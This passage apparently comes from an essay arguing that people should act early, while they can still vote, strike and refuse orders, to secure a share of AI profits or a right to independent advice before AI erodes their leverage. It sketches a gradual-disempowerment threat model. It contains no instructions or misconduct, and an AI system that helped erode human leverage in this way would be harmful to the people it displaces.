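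The timing of any response therefore matters a great deal. People can still vote, strike and refuse orders, and companies and governments still depend on their work. While that remains true, it would be much easier for people to secure a share of AI's profits or a legal right to an independent adviser. If they wait until the harm is obvious, they might no longer be able to do much about it by the time their advisers explain what went wrong.
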